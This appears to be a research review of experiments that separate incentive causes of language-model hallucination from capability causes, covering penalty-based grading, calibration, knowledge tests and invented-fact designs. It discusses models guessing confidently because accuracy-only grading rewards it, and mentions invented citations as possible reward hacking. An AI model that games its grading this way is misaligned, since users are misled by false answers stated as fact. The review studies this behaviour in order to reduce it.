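# Experiments that separate incentive causes from capability causes of hallucination in language models

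## The two explanations and what each predicts

A language model hallucinates when it gives a false answer as if it were true. Researchers have offered two broad explanations. The capability explanation is that the model lacks the fact, or can't tell that it lacks it. The incentive explanation is that the model could have said "I don't know" but training and testing have rewarded it for guessing. More knowledge or better self-assessment would help with the first cause, and a different scoring rule would help with the second, so it is worth finding out by experiment which explanation is right for which errors.

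In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. OpenAI's web post about the paper, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, adds that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

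The model could have gotten the birthday wrong for several reasons. It may never have learned the date, perhaps because the date appeared nowhere in its training text. It may have learned the date but failed to recall it from this wording. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that failures to retrieve, compare or apply knowledge cause hallucinations, as do gaps in knowledge. The model may also have lacked the date without any internal sign that it did, or had such a sign and answered anyway. Psychologists separate monitoring (assessing one's own state) from control (acting on the assessment). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, which may represent how good an answer is without reliably acting on that information.

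### Terms

An error has an incentive cause if the model guessed because guessing had earned more reward than abstaining (declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know"), so changing the reward would remove the error. It has a capability cause if the model lacks the fact, cannot recall it or cannot detect that it lacks it, so changing the reward alone would not remove the error. Most of the experiments count any wrong answer that is not an abstention as a hallucination, even if the model hedged it. This rule is coarse, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete.

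Pretraining fits a language model to a text corpus and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, first through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then through preference or reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. One reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same question. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one stage. With two checkpoints, researchers can ask the model the same questions before and after a stage of training.

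Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Forced-answer accuracy is the share it gets right when it must answer every question. If forced-answer accuracy is the same in two conditions, a difference in the number of wrong answers probably comes from something other than a change in the model's knowledge. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. Researchers can estimate it from the model's stated confidence, from the agreement among its repeated answers, or with a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations.

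### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues make two separate arguments in their paper, the first about base models. They claim that pretraining would lead to falsehoods even if the training text contained none. This cannot hold for every conceivable model, since one that always outputs "I don't know" never errs. They instead prove a link between a model's errors and its performance on the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones.

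Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Make up a test in which half the statements are valid, with the same frequencies as in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The language model can serve as a classifier on this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. Then

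err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the threshold.

The inequality follows from bounding two shares that add up to twice the classifier's error rate: the share of valid training text below the threshold and the share of all errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a model probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors above it is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid training text below the threshold is within δ of the total probability that the model gives to everything below the threshold. That total consists of the probability of errors, which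 counts towards err, and the probability of valid statements, which is at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| altogether. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Both correction terms tend to be small. One is small because errors far outnumber valid statements, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The other, δ, is a weak form of miscalibration (calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right). Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. The model that always says "I don't know" escapes the bound because its miscalibration is close to 1, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain in their notes on a lecture by Kalai in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*.

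The classifier's error rate depends on the kind of fact. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot work it out. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem subtracts δ and two further terms, which for birthdays are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a hundred million examples, these two terms total about two percentage points, so they barely change the 20% figure. With ten thousand, they total more than 20 points, so the bound gives no information.

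A model can also make errors when it isn't missing any facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, reliably counts letters. Language models receive text in chunks (here D/EEP/SEE/K), which makes individual letters hard to identify, and R1 gets around this by writing the letters out one at a time. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure to a poor model, which is still a capability cause.

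"Why Language Models Hallucinate" does not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything it couldn't answer. Post-training could in principle move a language model toward that behavior, so the paper needs a second argument to explain why so many errors remain afterward.

### Why accuracy grading favours guessing

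The second argument is that tests reward guessing. An accuracy-only reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that is unsure can earn the point only by guessing. Kalai and colleagues state formally in their Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. If Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and Model B is otherwise similar but always guesses when unsure, Model B gets the higher score.

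Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks, and nine of them grade in this way, including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench. The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

However, Observation 1 does not explain how a benchmark would change a model's behaviour. It describes the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the rubric, but a benchmark does not by itself change a model's weights. For grading to cause guessing, developers must either train on rewards that score answers the same way or use benchmark scores to choose between models and training recipes. Both seem likely, but Kalai and colleagues do not demonstrate either, writing only that optimizing for these benchmarks "may therefore foster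 hallucinations". The incentive to guess could also come from elsewhere in post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) considers preference training, which rewards answers that look well supported, and an invented citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it.

The paper attributes the origin of hallucinations to capability and their persistence to incentive, but it reports no experiment that separates the two causes. Vempala, one of its four authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and Naboulsi notes that the analysis does not separate capability from incentive empirically. The birthday question cannot separate them either. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates in three attempts suggest that it had no settled answer, but a person comparing the attempts can see that more easily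 than a model producing one of them. The example does not show whether the model had any usable sign of its ignorance while it was answering.

### When abstaining is the better choice

Kalai and colleagues propose a grading rule that makes honesty pay, and most experiments on the incentive cause use some version of it. The three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

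q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−λ) = q − λ(1 − q)

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when q − λ(1 − q) > 0. Collecting the terms in q gives q(1 + λ) > λ, or

q > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence target t: the model should answer when its probability of being right is above t. Solving for the penalty gives λ = t/(1 − t), so a target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 requires 3, and a target of 0.9 requires 9. The expected scores for answering at three levels of q are shown below. The model should abstain wherever the score is negative.

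| Confidence target t | Penalty λ | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy-only) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. For a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday, q is 1/365, and a penalty of just over 1/364 of a point makes "I don't know" the better reply. A moderate penalty has much less effect on a model that is usually right. Horokh and Rizzo mention a 2026 evaluation by Anthropic that scores +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and they point out that a model with better than even odds of being right still gains from guessing.

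*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the formula t/(1 − t) correctly but lists the middle case as "t = 0.75 (penalty 2)", where the formula gives 3. OpenAI's own copy has the same number, so the error didn't come from file conversion. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 2/3. Copying the printed pair into a prompt would give contradictory instructions to a model with q = 0.7, because it should abstain under the stated target, but the stated penalty makes answering worth 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = +0.1 points. The mistake is small and doesn't affect the paper's argument, but anyone comparing experiments at "75% confidence" should check which penalty each one used. A few lines later, the paper also mistakenly has the model say "I don't know" when its probability of being correct is greater, rather than less, than the target.

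Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the target. If models don't know the penalty, no single model can be best for every value of it unless it is always correct. If they do know it, the best policy is always to answer when q is above the stated target and otherwise abstain. They call this behavioral calibration, and an examiner can check for it by raising the target and watching how accuracy and error rates change, without asking the model to state its confidence.

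### Poor self-knowledge

All of this assumes the model has some estimate of q. If the estimate is poor, a penalty may change how often the model abstains without changing which questions it abstains on.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish between the boundary of a model's knowledge and the model's awareness of that boundary. They argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy came from expanding the boundary. They also warn against treating good calibration as good self-knowledge. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

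Under the grading rule, with 100 questions and a penalty of 1, that model answers everything and scores 60 − 40 = 20. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the model's confidence is always below that, so it abstains on everything and scores 0. Its wrong answers fall from 40 to 0, but its correct answers also fall from 60 to 0. A model with the same knowledge and perfect discrimination would have abstained on the 40 questions it would get wrong and still answered the other 60. An experimenter who counted only wrong answers could not tell these two models apart, and would report in both cases that changing the incentive had eliminated the hallucinations.

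Real models fall in the middle. Their discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, they had to give up 52% of the correct answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The review relies mostly on older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may score higher, but the relation between discrimination and lost answers does not depend on the model's age.

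The wording of an ordinary answer does little to show whether a model failed to recognize its error or recognized it and did not say so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, and hedging separated wrong from right with an AUROC of only 0.56. Both explanations fit these results, since a model would write this way if it had no sense of its errors, or if it had one but had never been rewarded for expressing it.

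A model can also appear to know what it knows when it is only responding to how difficult a question looks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on difficult-looking questions may improve practical reliability without reflecting any self-knowledge. For example, a model might learn to abstain whenever a name looks obscure. It would then decline some questions it could have answered and still get some familiar-looking ones wrong.

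Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) take the objection much further in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that the incentive account presupposes a model that can detect its own ignorance, and that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can't do this because it computes a likely continuation, and an abstention is just one more learned pattern of words. They are right about the presupposition, but their claim about transformers is hard to accept. An AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 means that a model's confidence contains some information about whether its answer is correct, and training can make "I don't know" a likely continuation in the right places as well as the wrong ones. Their evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", an external checker that compares a model's claims with a structured database and forces an abstention when a claim fails. This is good evidence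 that looking facts up stops false answers, but it doesn't test the effect of a different reward.

Poor self-knowledge is therefore hard to assign to one explanation. By the definitions above it is a capability cause, since a model cannot act on a distinction it is unable to draw, but the reward may have produced it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training degrades uncertainty signals present in base models. If one reward can degrade such a signal, a different reward might restore it. When a model makes fewer errors after retraining with a penalty, it may therefore have become more willing to abstain or better at knowing when to abstain. To find out which, researchers have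 to measure discrimination separately, before and after retraining.

### Predictions

Nearly every error discussed here involves some gap in knowledge, because a model that has a fact and can recall it does not need to guess. Ignorance is therefore a rival to the other two causes only if it is taken to explain an error fully. According to Naboulsi, invented citations should then become more frequent as real ones become harder to produce, and nothing else should affect their frequency. The predictions below likewise treat each cause as if it acted alone, though an error may have more than one cause.

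Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its knowledge almost certainly stays the same. If incentives cause the hallucinations, abstentions should increase with the penalty and occur mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. If the cause is the model's poor ability to judge which of its answers are correct, it should abstain at nearly the same rate on questions it would have got right and wrong. The result is harder to interpret if the penalty does not change the model's behavior. Lack of knowledge alone would produce that result, but so would a habit of guessing that post-training had made too strong for one sentence in a prompt to undo.

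Changing the reward during training directly tests whether incentives cause the model to guess, provided that the training does not also teach the facts on the test. Forced-answer accuracy, measured by requiring the model to answer every question, is used to check for this. If it stays level while wrong answers turn into abstentions and most correct answers remain, the result supports the incentive explanation.

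Asking the model about a fact it has been taught is a weak test, because all three causes predict a correct answer. It is more informative to ask similar questions about facts the model was not taught, with a penalty for wrong answers. A model with good self-knowledge should answer the taught questions and decline the others.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the easiest experiment to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret because post-training changes much besides the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues predict only that hallucinations will persist through post-training, not that they will increase. Yona and colleagues observe that base models seldom express doubt unprompted, so a low abstention rate in a base model isn't evidence that it was rewarded for guessing.

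| Intervention | Ignorance | Poor self-knowledge | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a penalty in the prompt | Wrong answers stay about the same and follow the rarity of the fact | Abstentions may increase, but they remove correct and wrong answers nearly alike | Abstentions increase with the penalty, mainly on questions the model would get wrong; a strong habit from training may mask this |
| Change the reward in training, without teaching the tested facts | Little change in wrong answers or in forced-answer accuracy | Wrong answers fall at a high cost in correct ones, unless training also improves discrimination | Wrong answers become abstentions, most correct answers survive, and forced-answer accuracy stays level |
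| Teach the missing fact | The error disappears; errors on untaught facts remain | The error disappears; under a penalty the model still cannot separate taught from untaught questions | The error disappears; the model guesses on untaught questions under an accuracy-only reward and abstains on them once a penalty governs its behaviour |
| Compare a base model with its post-trained version | Similar forced-answer accuracy, with errors on the same rare facts | Confidence separates right from wrong poorly in both, or worse after post-training | With similar forced-answer accuracy and discrimination, the post-trained model guesses where abstaining was open to it, most clearly if its rewards favoured guessing |

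## How to establish what a model knows before testing why it errs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. After retraining with a penalty for wrong answers, it gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. At least two explanations fit these totals. The penalty may have turned 30 wrong guesses into abstentions, as the incentive explanation predicts. Or the training may have taught the model 15 of the missing facts and also made it abstain on 15 questions it used to get right and 15 it used to get wrong. In that case, half of the drop in errors would come from new knowledge, and the model would abstain as often on questions it knew as on questions it didn't.

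Forced-answer accuracy would reveal the second case by rising from 50% to 65%. But it is an average, so it would stay the same if the model had learned 15 facts and forgotten 15 others. Experimenters therefore need a question-by-question record of what the model knew before they changed anything. They need this record even when they only state a penalty in the prompt, to check whether the model abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

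Researchers also have to decide what counts as knowing. Under the three-way reward, whether the model should answer depends on q, its chance of being right, which can take any value from 0 to 1. A model that produces the right date once in 50 attempts may have picked up something about it. But if a wrong answer loses even a tenth of a point, the model should still abstain, because answering would earn 0.02 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.078 points on average. Researchers have used very different thresholds for counting a fact as known.

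### Repeated sampling

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In *TruthRL*, a study of training models with a three-way reward, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct.

Detecting a fact that a model recalls only occasionally takes many samples. If the right answer appears with probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.02, the chance of missing it is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82 with 10 samples and 0.98²⁵⁶ = 0.006 with 256. Finding no right answers in 256 samples is good evidence that the model gives the right answer less than about 1.2% of the time, since any higher rate would produce that result in under 5% of cases.

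These figures apply to how often the answer appears under the chosen sampling settings, and that rate may differ from the model's own probability for the answer. Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely words even likelier, and a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the model gives 98% to a single wrong one-word answer and 2% to the correct one, the wrong answer alone passes the 90% threshold, so the correct one never appears, no matter how many samples are drawn.

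The prompt also has to require an answer. If the model can abstain, the test may classify a cautious model as ignorant, because "I don't know" is not a correct answer.

Extra samples make a model more likely to pass by luck. The table below shows how often a model that knows nothing and guesses evenly among the possible answers would be right at least once.

| Question | Chance that one guess is right | At least one hit in 10 | At least one hit in 256 |
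|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1/2 | 99.9% | about 100% |
| Four options | 1/4 | 94% | about 100% |
| Birth year within a 50-year range | 1/50 | 18% | 99.4% |
| Birthday | 1/365 | 3% | 50% |
| Random six-digit number | 1/1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.03% |

On a four-option question, 256 samples would almost never show that a model was ignorant, because it could pass the test by guessing. CRAG, the question set on which Wei and colleagues trained their models, includes comparison questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, and a guessing model would pass on nearly all of these. For birth years, a lucky guess has the same 2% rate as the half-remembered fact in the calculation above, so no number of samples can distinguish them.

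Comparing the model's success rate with the rate expected from guessing helps show whether it knows the answer. If a four-option question is asked 256 times, a model that guesses evenly would be right about 64 times, with a standard deviation of 7, so 100 correct answers would indicate some knowledge. But real models don't guess evenly. A model that always picks the first option would be right either every time or never, so experimenters should at least shuffle the options and preferably remove them. Open questions have a similar problem. A model asked the nationality of a painter it has never encountered may say "French" most of the time and often be right. Asking the same question about invented painters would show how often it says "French" when it knows nothing about the painter.

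Because one success in 256 is enough to pass, this method identifies questions the model can't answer more reliably than questions it can. The results also go out of date. Wei and colleagues used their labels to give extra reward for abstaining on unknown questions. This did not improve on the plain three-way reward, and they suggested that a one-off test misses changes in the model's knowledge during training. The test is therefore worth repeating whenever a model is retrained.

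### Rewording the question

Sampling a model repeatedly tests only one wording of a question, and the model may fail on that wording but succeed on another. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count knowledge as accessible if any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They combined up to 30 paraphrases of each question, none of which added hints, with several instructions and five sampling settings.

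Kim and colleagues call an error a semantic illusion if the model gets the original question wrong but succeeds in at least one other attempt. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If the model answers wrongly in every attempt and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If no attempt succeeds but the model expresses doubt at least once, they class the question as expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

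The questions were labelled twice, first with three instructions that asked only for a short answer and then with a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The shares below are for ten paraphrases per question.

| Category | Any correct answer? | Any expression of doubt? | Share of errors, three instructions | Share of errors, fourth instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
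| Semantic illusion | Yes | Either | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | No | No | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | Yes | 2% | 32% |

Ten paraphrases seem to be enough for fairly stable labels, which agree with those from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. More paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit.

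The 62% is weak evidence that ignorance explains only a minority of errors, because one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as known. On the median question among semantic illusions, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. If q is 0.17, answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.17/0.83, or about 0.2 points. With a penalty of 1, the model should abstain, but an experimenter who had listed the fact as known would wrongly count that as excessive caution.

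Some of the successes may also be lucky guesses. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings make 150 attempts. If these were independent, a guess with a 2% chance of being right would succeed at least once in 95% of cases. The attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure is lower, but it could still be large for questions with few plausible answers. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the correct answer more probable, which is good evidence against hidden hints but not against lucky guesses.

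On average, seven existing methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 3.9% of the confabulations. The labels therefore predict which errors are easier to fix. But this doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, because a second attempt is also more likely to succeed when a question has few possible answers.

Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% once an instruction allowed the models to express doubt. This supports the incentive explanation less strongly than it appears to, because each question had 50 attempts with the new instruction, and a single expression of doubt was enough to move it out of the confabulation category. The table also doesn't show whether the models abstained just as often on questions they could answer. It omits questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording, and a semantic illusion keeps its label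 however often the model abstains on it.

### Errors made despite knowledge

A stricter test requires the model to be right every time. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each question from each of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The model produced one answer by always picking the most likely next word and the other five by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Each prompt contained three example questions with answers. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were correct and as not knowing it if none were, and they set aside the questions with mixed results.

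On TriviaQA, the models knew 65–67% of the answers by this test and failed all six attempts on 29–32%. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, they knew 31–35% and failed all six attempts on 60–64%. Only 3–5% of questions fell in between, probably in part because a low temperature makes a model repeat the same answer.

Six wrong answers are only weak evidence that a model doesn't know something, although six correct ones are decent evidence that it does. If the right answer appeared in 20% of samples, five samples would all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The 256-sample test is much better for finding unknown questions, so an experimenter could sensibly combine it with the six-answer test.

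Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again with different prompts, this time with one example instead of three. They used four kinds of prompt:

- Truthful prompts told the model to be accurate and factual.
- Persona prompts imitated a particular kind of speaker, such as a hesitant person asking for help.
- The Alice-Bob prompt described two students taking a hard test, in which Alice asks the questions and Bob, the weaker student, tries his best to answer.
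- Realistic prompts imitated ordinary requests or followed standard advice on prompt writing. One included the instruction "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about."

The table gives the share of known questions that each model now got wrong.

| Model and question set | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.73% | 3.97% | 4.05% | 4.22% |
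| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.21% | 5.32% | 4.85% | 6.18% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.94% | 4.94% | 5.93% | 6.38% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.07% | 8.24% | 8.97% | 8.98% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 10.59% | 11.86% | 12.57% | 13.91% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.16% | 9.67% | 12.52% | 12.32% |

In one case, Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

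The Alice-Bob prompt is artificial. It contains deliberate typing errors, a statement that students need only half marks to pass, and the advice that "It is better to guss then to not answer at all". This advice gives the model an incentive to guess in an experiment meant to measure something else. The model may also answer wrongly because it is playing the weaker student. The realistic prompts are much closer to normal use, and annotators in a small study rated them as neutral. Error rates with these prompts are only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points lower than with Alice-Bob, so most of the errors do not depend on the artificial scenario.

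Chance does not explain most of them either. If a seventh answer were drawn in the same way as the first six, and exactly one of the seven were wrong, the wrong answer would be six times as likely to be among the first six as to be the seventh. A wrong answer among the first six would have put the question in the middle group, so chance errors on known questions should number at most about a sixth of that group. This limit is 0.9% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 2.6% in Natural Questions, well below the rates in the table.

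Something about the new prompts must have caused the rest of the errors, but it may not have been the instructions. The new prompts also have one example instead of three, which gives the model less guidance on the kind of answer wanted and may have caused some of these errors. Testing a prompt with one example and no other change would show how many.

Simhi and colleagues checked their division of questions into known and unknown by using steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers. They computed the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers, then added it at 48 places in the network. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% on unknown ones. This gap supports the division, although most errors in both groups remained uncorrected.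 The corrections on unknown questions suggest that some were lucky guesses or that the models did know some of the answers.

Errors on known questions look more like failures of recall than results of the incentive to guess, since a model that can recall the answer gains nothing by guessing. Simhi and colleagues also found that models make some of these errors with high certainty, and a penalty for wrong answers would not lead a model to abstain when its certainty is high. The incentive explanation makes its clearest predictions about unknown questions, where the model can only guess or abstain.

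*HACK* also shows why experimenters can't reuse a list of known questions from another model. The overlap between two models' known questions (the number shared divided by the number on either list) was about 0.82 for TriviaQA and 0.64 for Natural Questions. The overlap between their errors on questions both models knew was only 0.09 to 0.16.

### Obscure and invented items

Another approach is to ask about things that do not exist, so the model can't know the answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used invented items to interpret the results of its main benchmark, a set of long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model from late 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% on this benchmark without web search and 30.2% with it. These rates could not show whether models were inventing material freely or struggling to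 be precise about obscure subjects.

The researchers wrote 350 short questions, 200 of which form a controlled comparison. Of these, 50 are about real artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries, 50 are about invented artworks, 50 are about real research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and 50 are about invented papers. Real and invented items share question templates. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, a real work, and another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented artist. The remaining 150 questions, on geography, history and science, mix extremely obscure facts with invented ones.

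For both artworks and papers, the models tended to abstain on invented items but give false answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training data. A model trained on that trace has some chance of being right, so it has an incentive to guess.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because the reward is the same for both kinds of item. The models might instead be using familiarity with a name as a sign that they know the facts. Karmakar's name may appear in a model's training text without the size of "Surface 6". If the model can't distinguish recognizing the name from knowing the size, its false answer results from poor self-knowledge. Asking the same questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers would help separate this from an incentive to guess.

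The difference between real and invented items still shows that the models had some usable sign of ignorance, which is further evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim about transformers. That sign may be superficial, because titles like "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sound made up, and a model could abstain on that basis alone. Experimenters can reduce this risk by recombining real names and ordinary title words, as long as they check that the result does not match a real work.

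Obscurity is also an unreliable guide to what a model knows. As Fan and colleagues note, what counts as niche knowledge depends on the model's training data, so abstaining on an obscure paper may be sensible for one model and overcautious for another. Within a model family, the abstention rate can also change with reasoning. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Experimenters therefore have to keep reasoning effort fixed while they vary the reward.

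### Teaching invented facts

Experimenters have the most control when they put the facts into the model themselves. They can write biographies of invented people, randomly decide which facts to include and how often, and train the model on the text. One birthplace might appear once, another ten times and another a hundred times, each time in different words. In real text, the facts repeated most often are usually also the easier or more famous ones, and random assignment prevents this.

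This method can also separate familiarity with a name from knowledge of a fact, which the comparison of obscure and invented artworks could not do. It needs three groups of people:

| Group | Name appears in training | Tested fact appears in training | Best response under a substantial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught fact | Yes | Yes | Answer |
| Familiar name, withheld fact | Yes | No | Abstain |
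| New name | No | No | Abstain |

Suppose the model abstains when a name is new but guesses when it recognizes the name and was never taught the fact. If a penalty stops the guessing without reducing correct answers, that supports the incentive explanation. If the guessing continues, or stops only when the model also abstains on facts it was taught, the model probably can't distinguish recognizing a name from knowing the fact.

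The experimenter can also choose facts that are almost impossible to guess. If each person has a random six-digit membership number, a model that has never seen a given number has about a 0.03% chance of producing it in 256 attempts. Facts that are easier to guess, such as birthplaces, are useful for checking the sampling and rewording tests. The model can't know a withheld fact, so the share of withheld facts that a test labels as known is the rate of lucky guesses.

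Teaching a model the facts may change how it handles questions it can't answer. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers raised hallucination rates in tests without document retrieval, probably because it trained the models to produce answers they did not know. A model has no prior knowledge of invented biographies, so teaching them as questions and answers could create the habit of guessing that the experiment is meant to explain. It seems safer to teach them as ordinary articles and to measure abstention on unrelated questions before and after this training. Every version of the model should then start from the same checkpoint, so that they differ only in the later reward.

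Even after training on a fact a hundred times, a model may fail to recall it when the question uses different words, so invented facts taught to a model need the same forced-answer and rewording tests as real ones. Training a small model from scratch would give complete control over its training data, but a small model may be unable to follow an instruction that states a penalty. A large pretrained model can follow the instruction, but the invented facts will be recent, isolated additions to a large body of older knowledge. Results from taught facts are therefore more convincing if questions about real facts give the same pattern.

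### A checklist for choosing questions

- Use questions with short, checkable answers and many plausible values. Avoid multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and narrow ranges such as birth years.
- Test each model separately, and require an answer to every question. Keep the number of examples, the sampling settings and the reasoning effort the same as in the main experiment.
- Ask each question in about ten wordings, with repeated samples of each, and record the share of correct answers as well as whether any was correct.
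- Measure the rate of lucky guesses by asking the same kinds of question about invented or withheld facts.
- Select one group of questions that the model almost always answers correctly and another that it answers no better than a guesser would. Add a third group with intermediate success rates, because the best choice there should change as the penalty rises.
- Use one set of answers to sort the questions into groups and a fresh set to measure the effect of the reward. Otherwise some questions will be in the wrong group through luck, and their later results will look like an effect.
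- Keep the tested facts out of any later training data, and repeat the knowledge test on every question after retraining.

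## Changing the stated penalty while the model stays the same

Once researchers have a record of what a model knows, the easiest experiment is to ask it the same questions several times and change only the penalty stated in the prompt. This requires no training, and researchers can do it with commercial models whose weights are private.

### Procedure

Every prompt should allow the model to abstain, including the control prompt that mentions no penalty. Otherwise the experimenter changes both the penalty and the option to abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did this in *Honesty over Accuracy*. For arithmetic problems, they told the model in the control prompt that it could output "I don't know". The other prompts added payoffs, such as +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, and the instruction "You should provide an answer that maximizes the expected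 reward." For multiple-choice questions, they made "I don't know" a fifth option in every condition.

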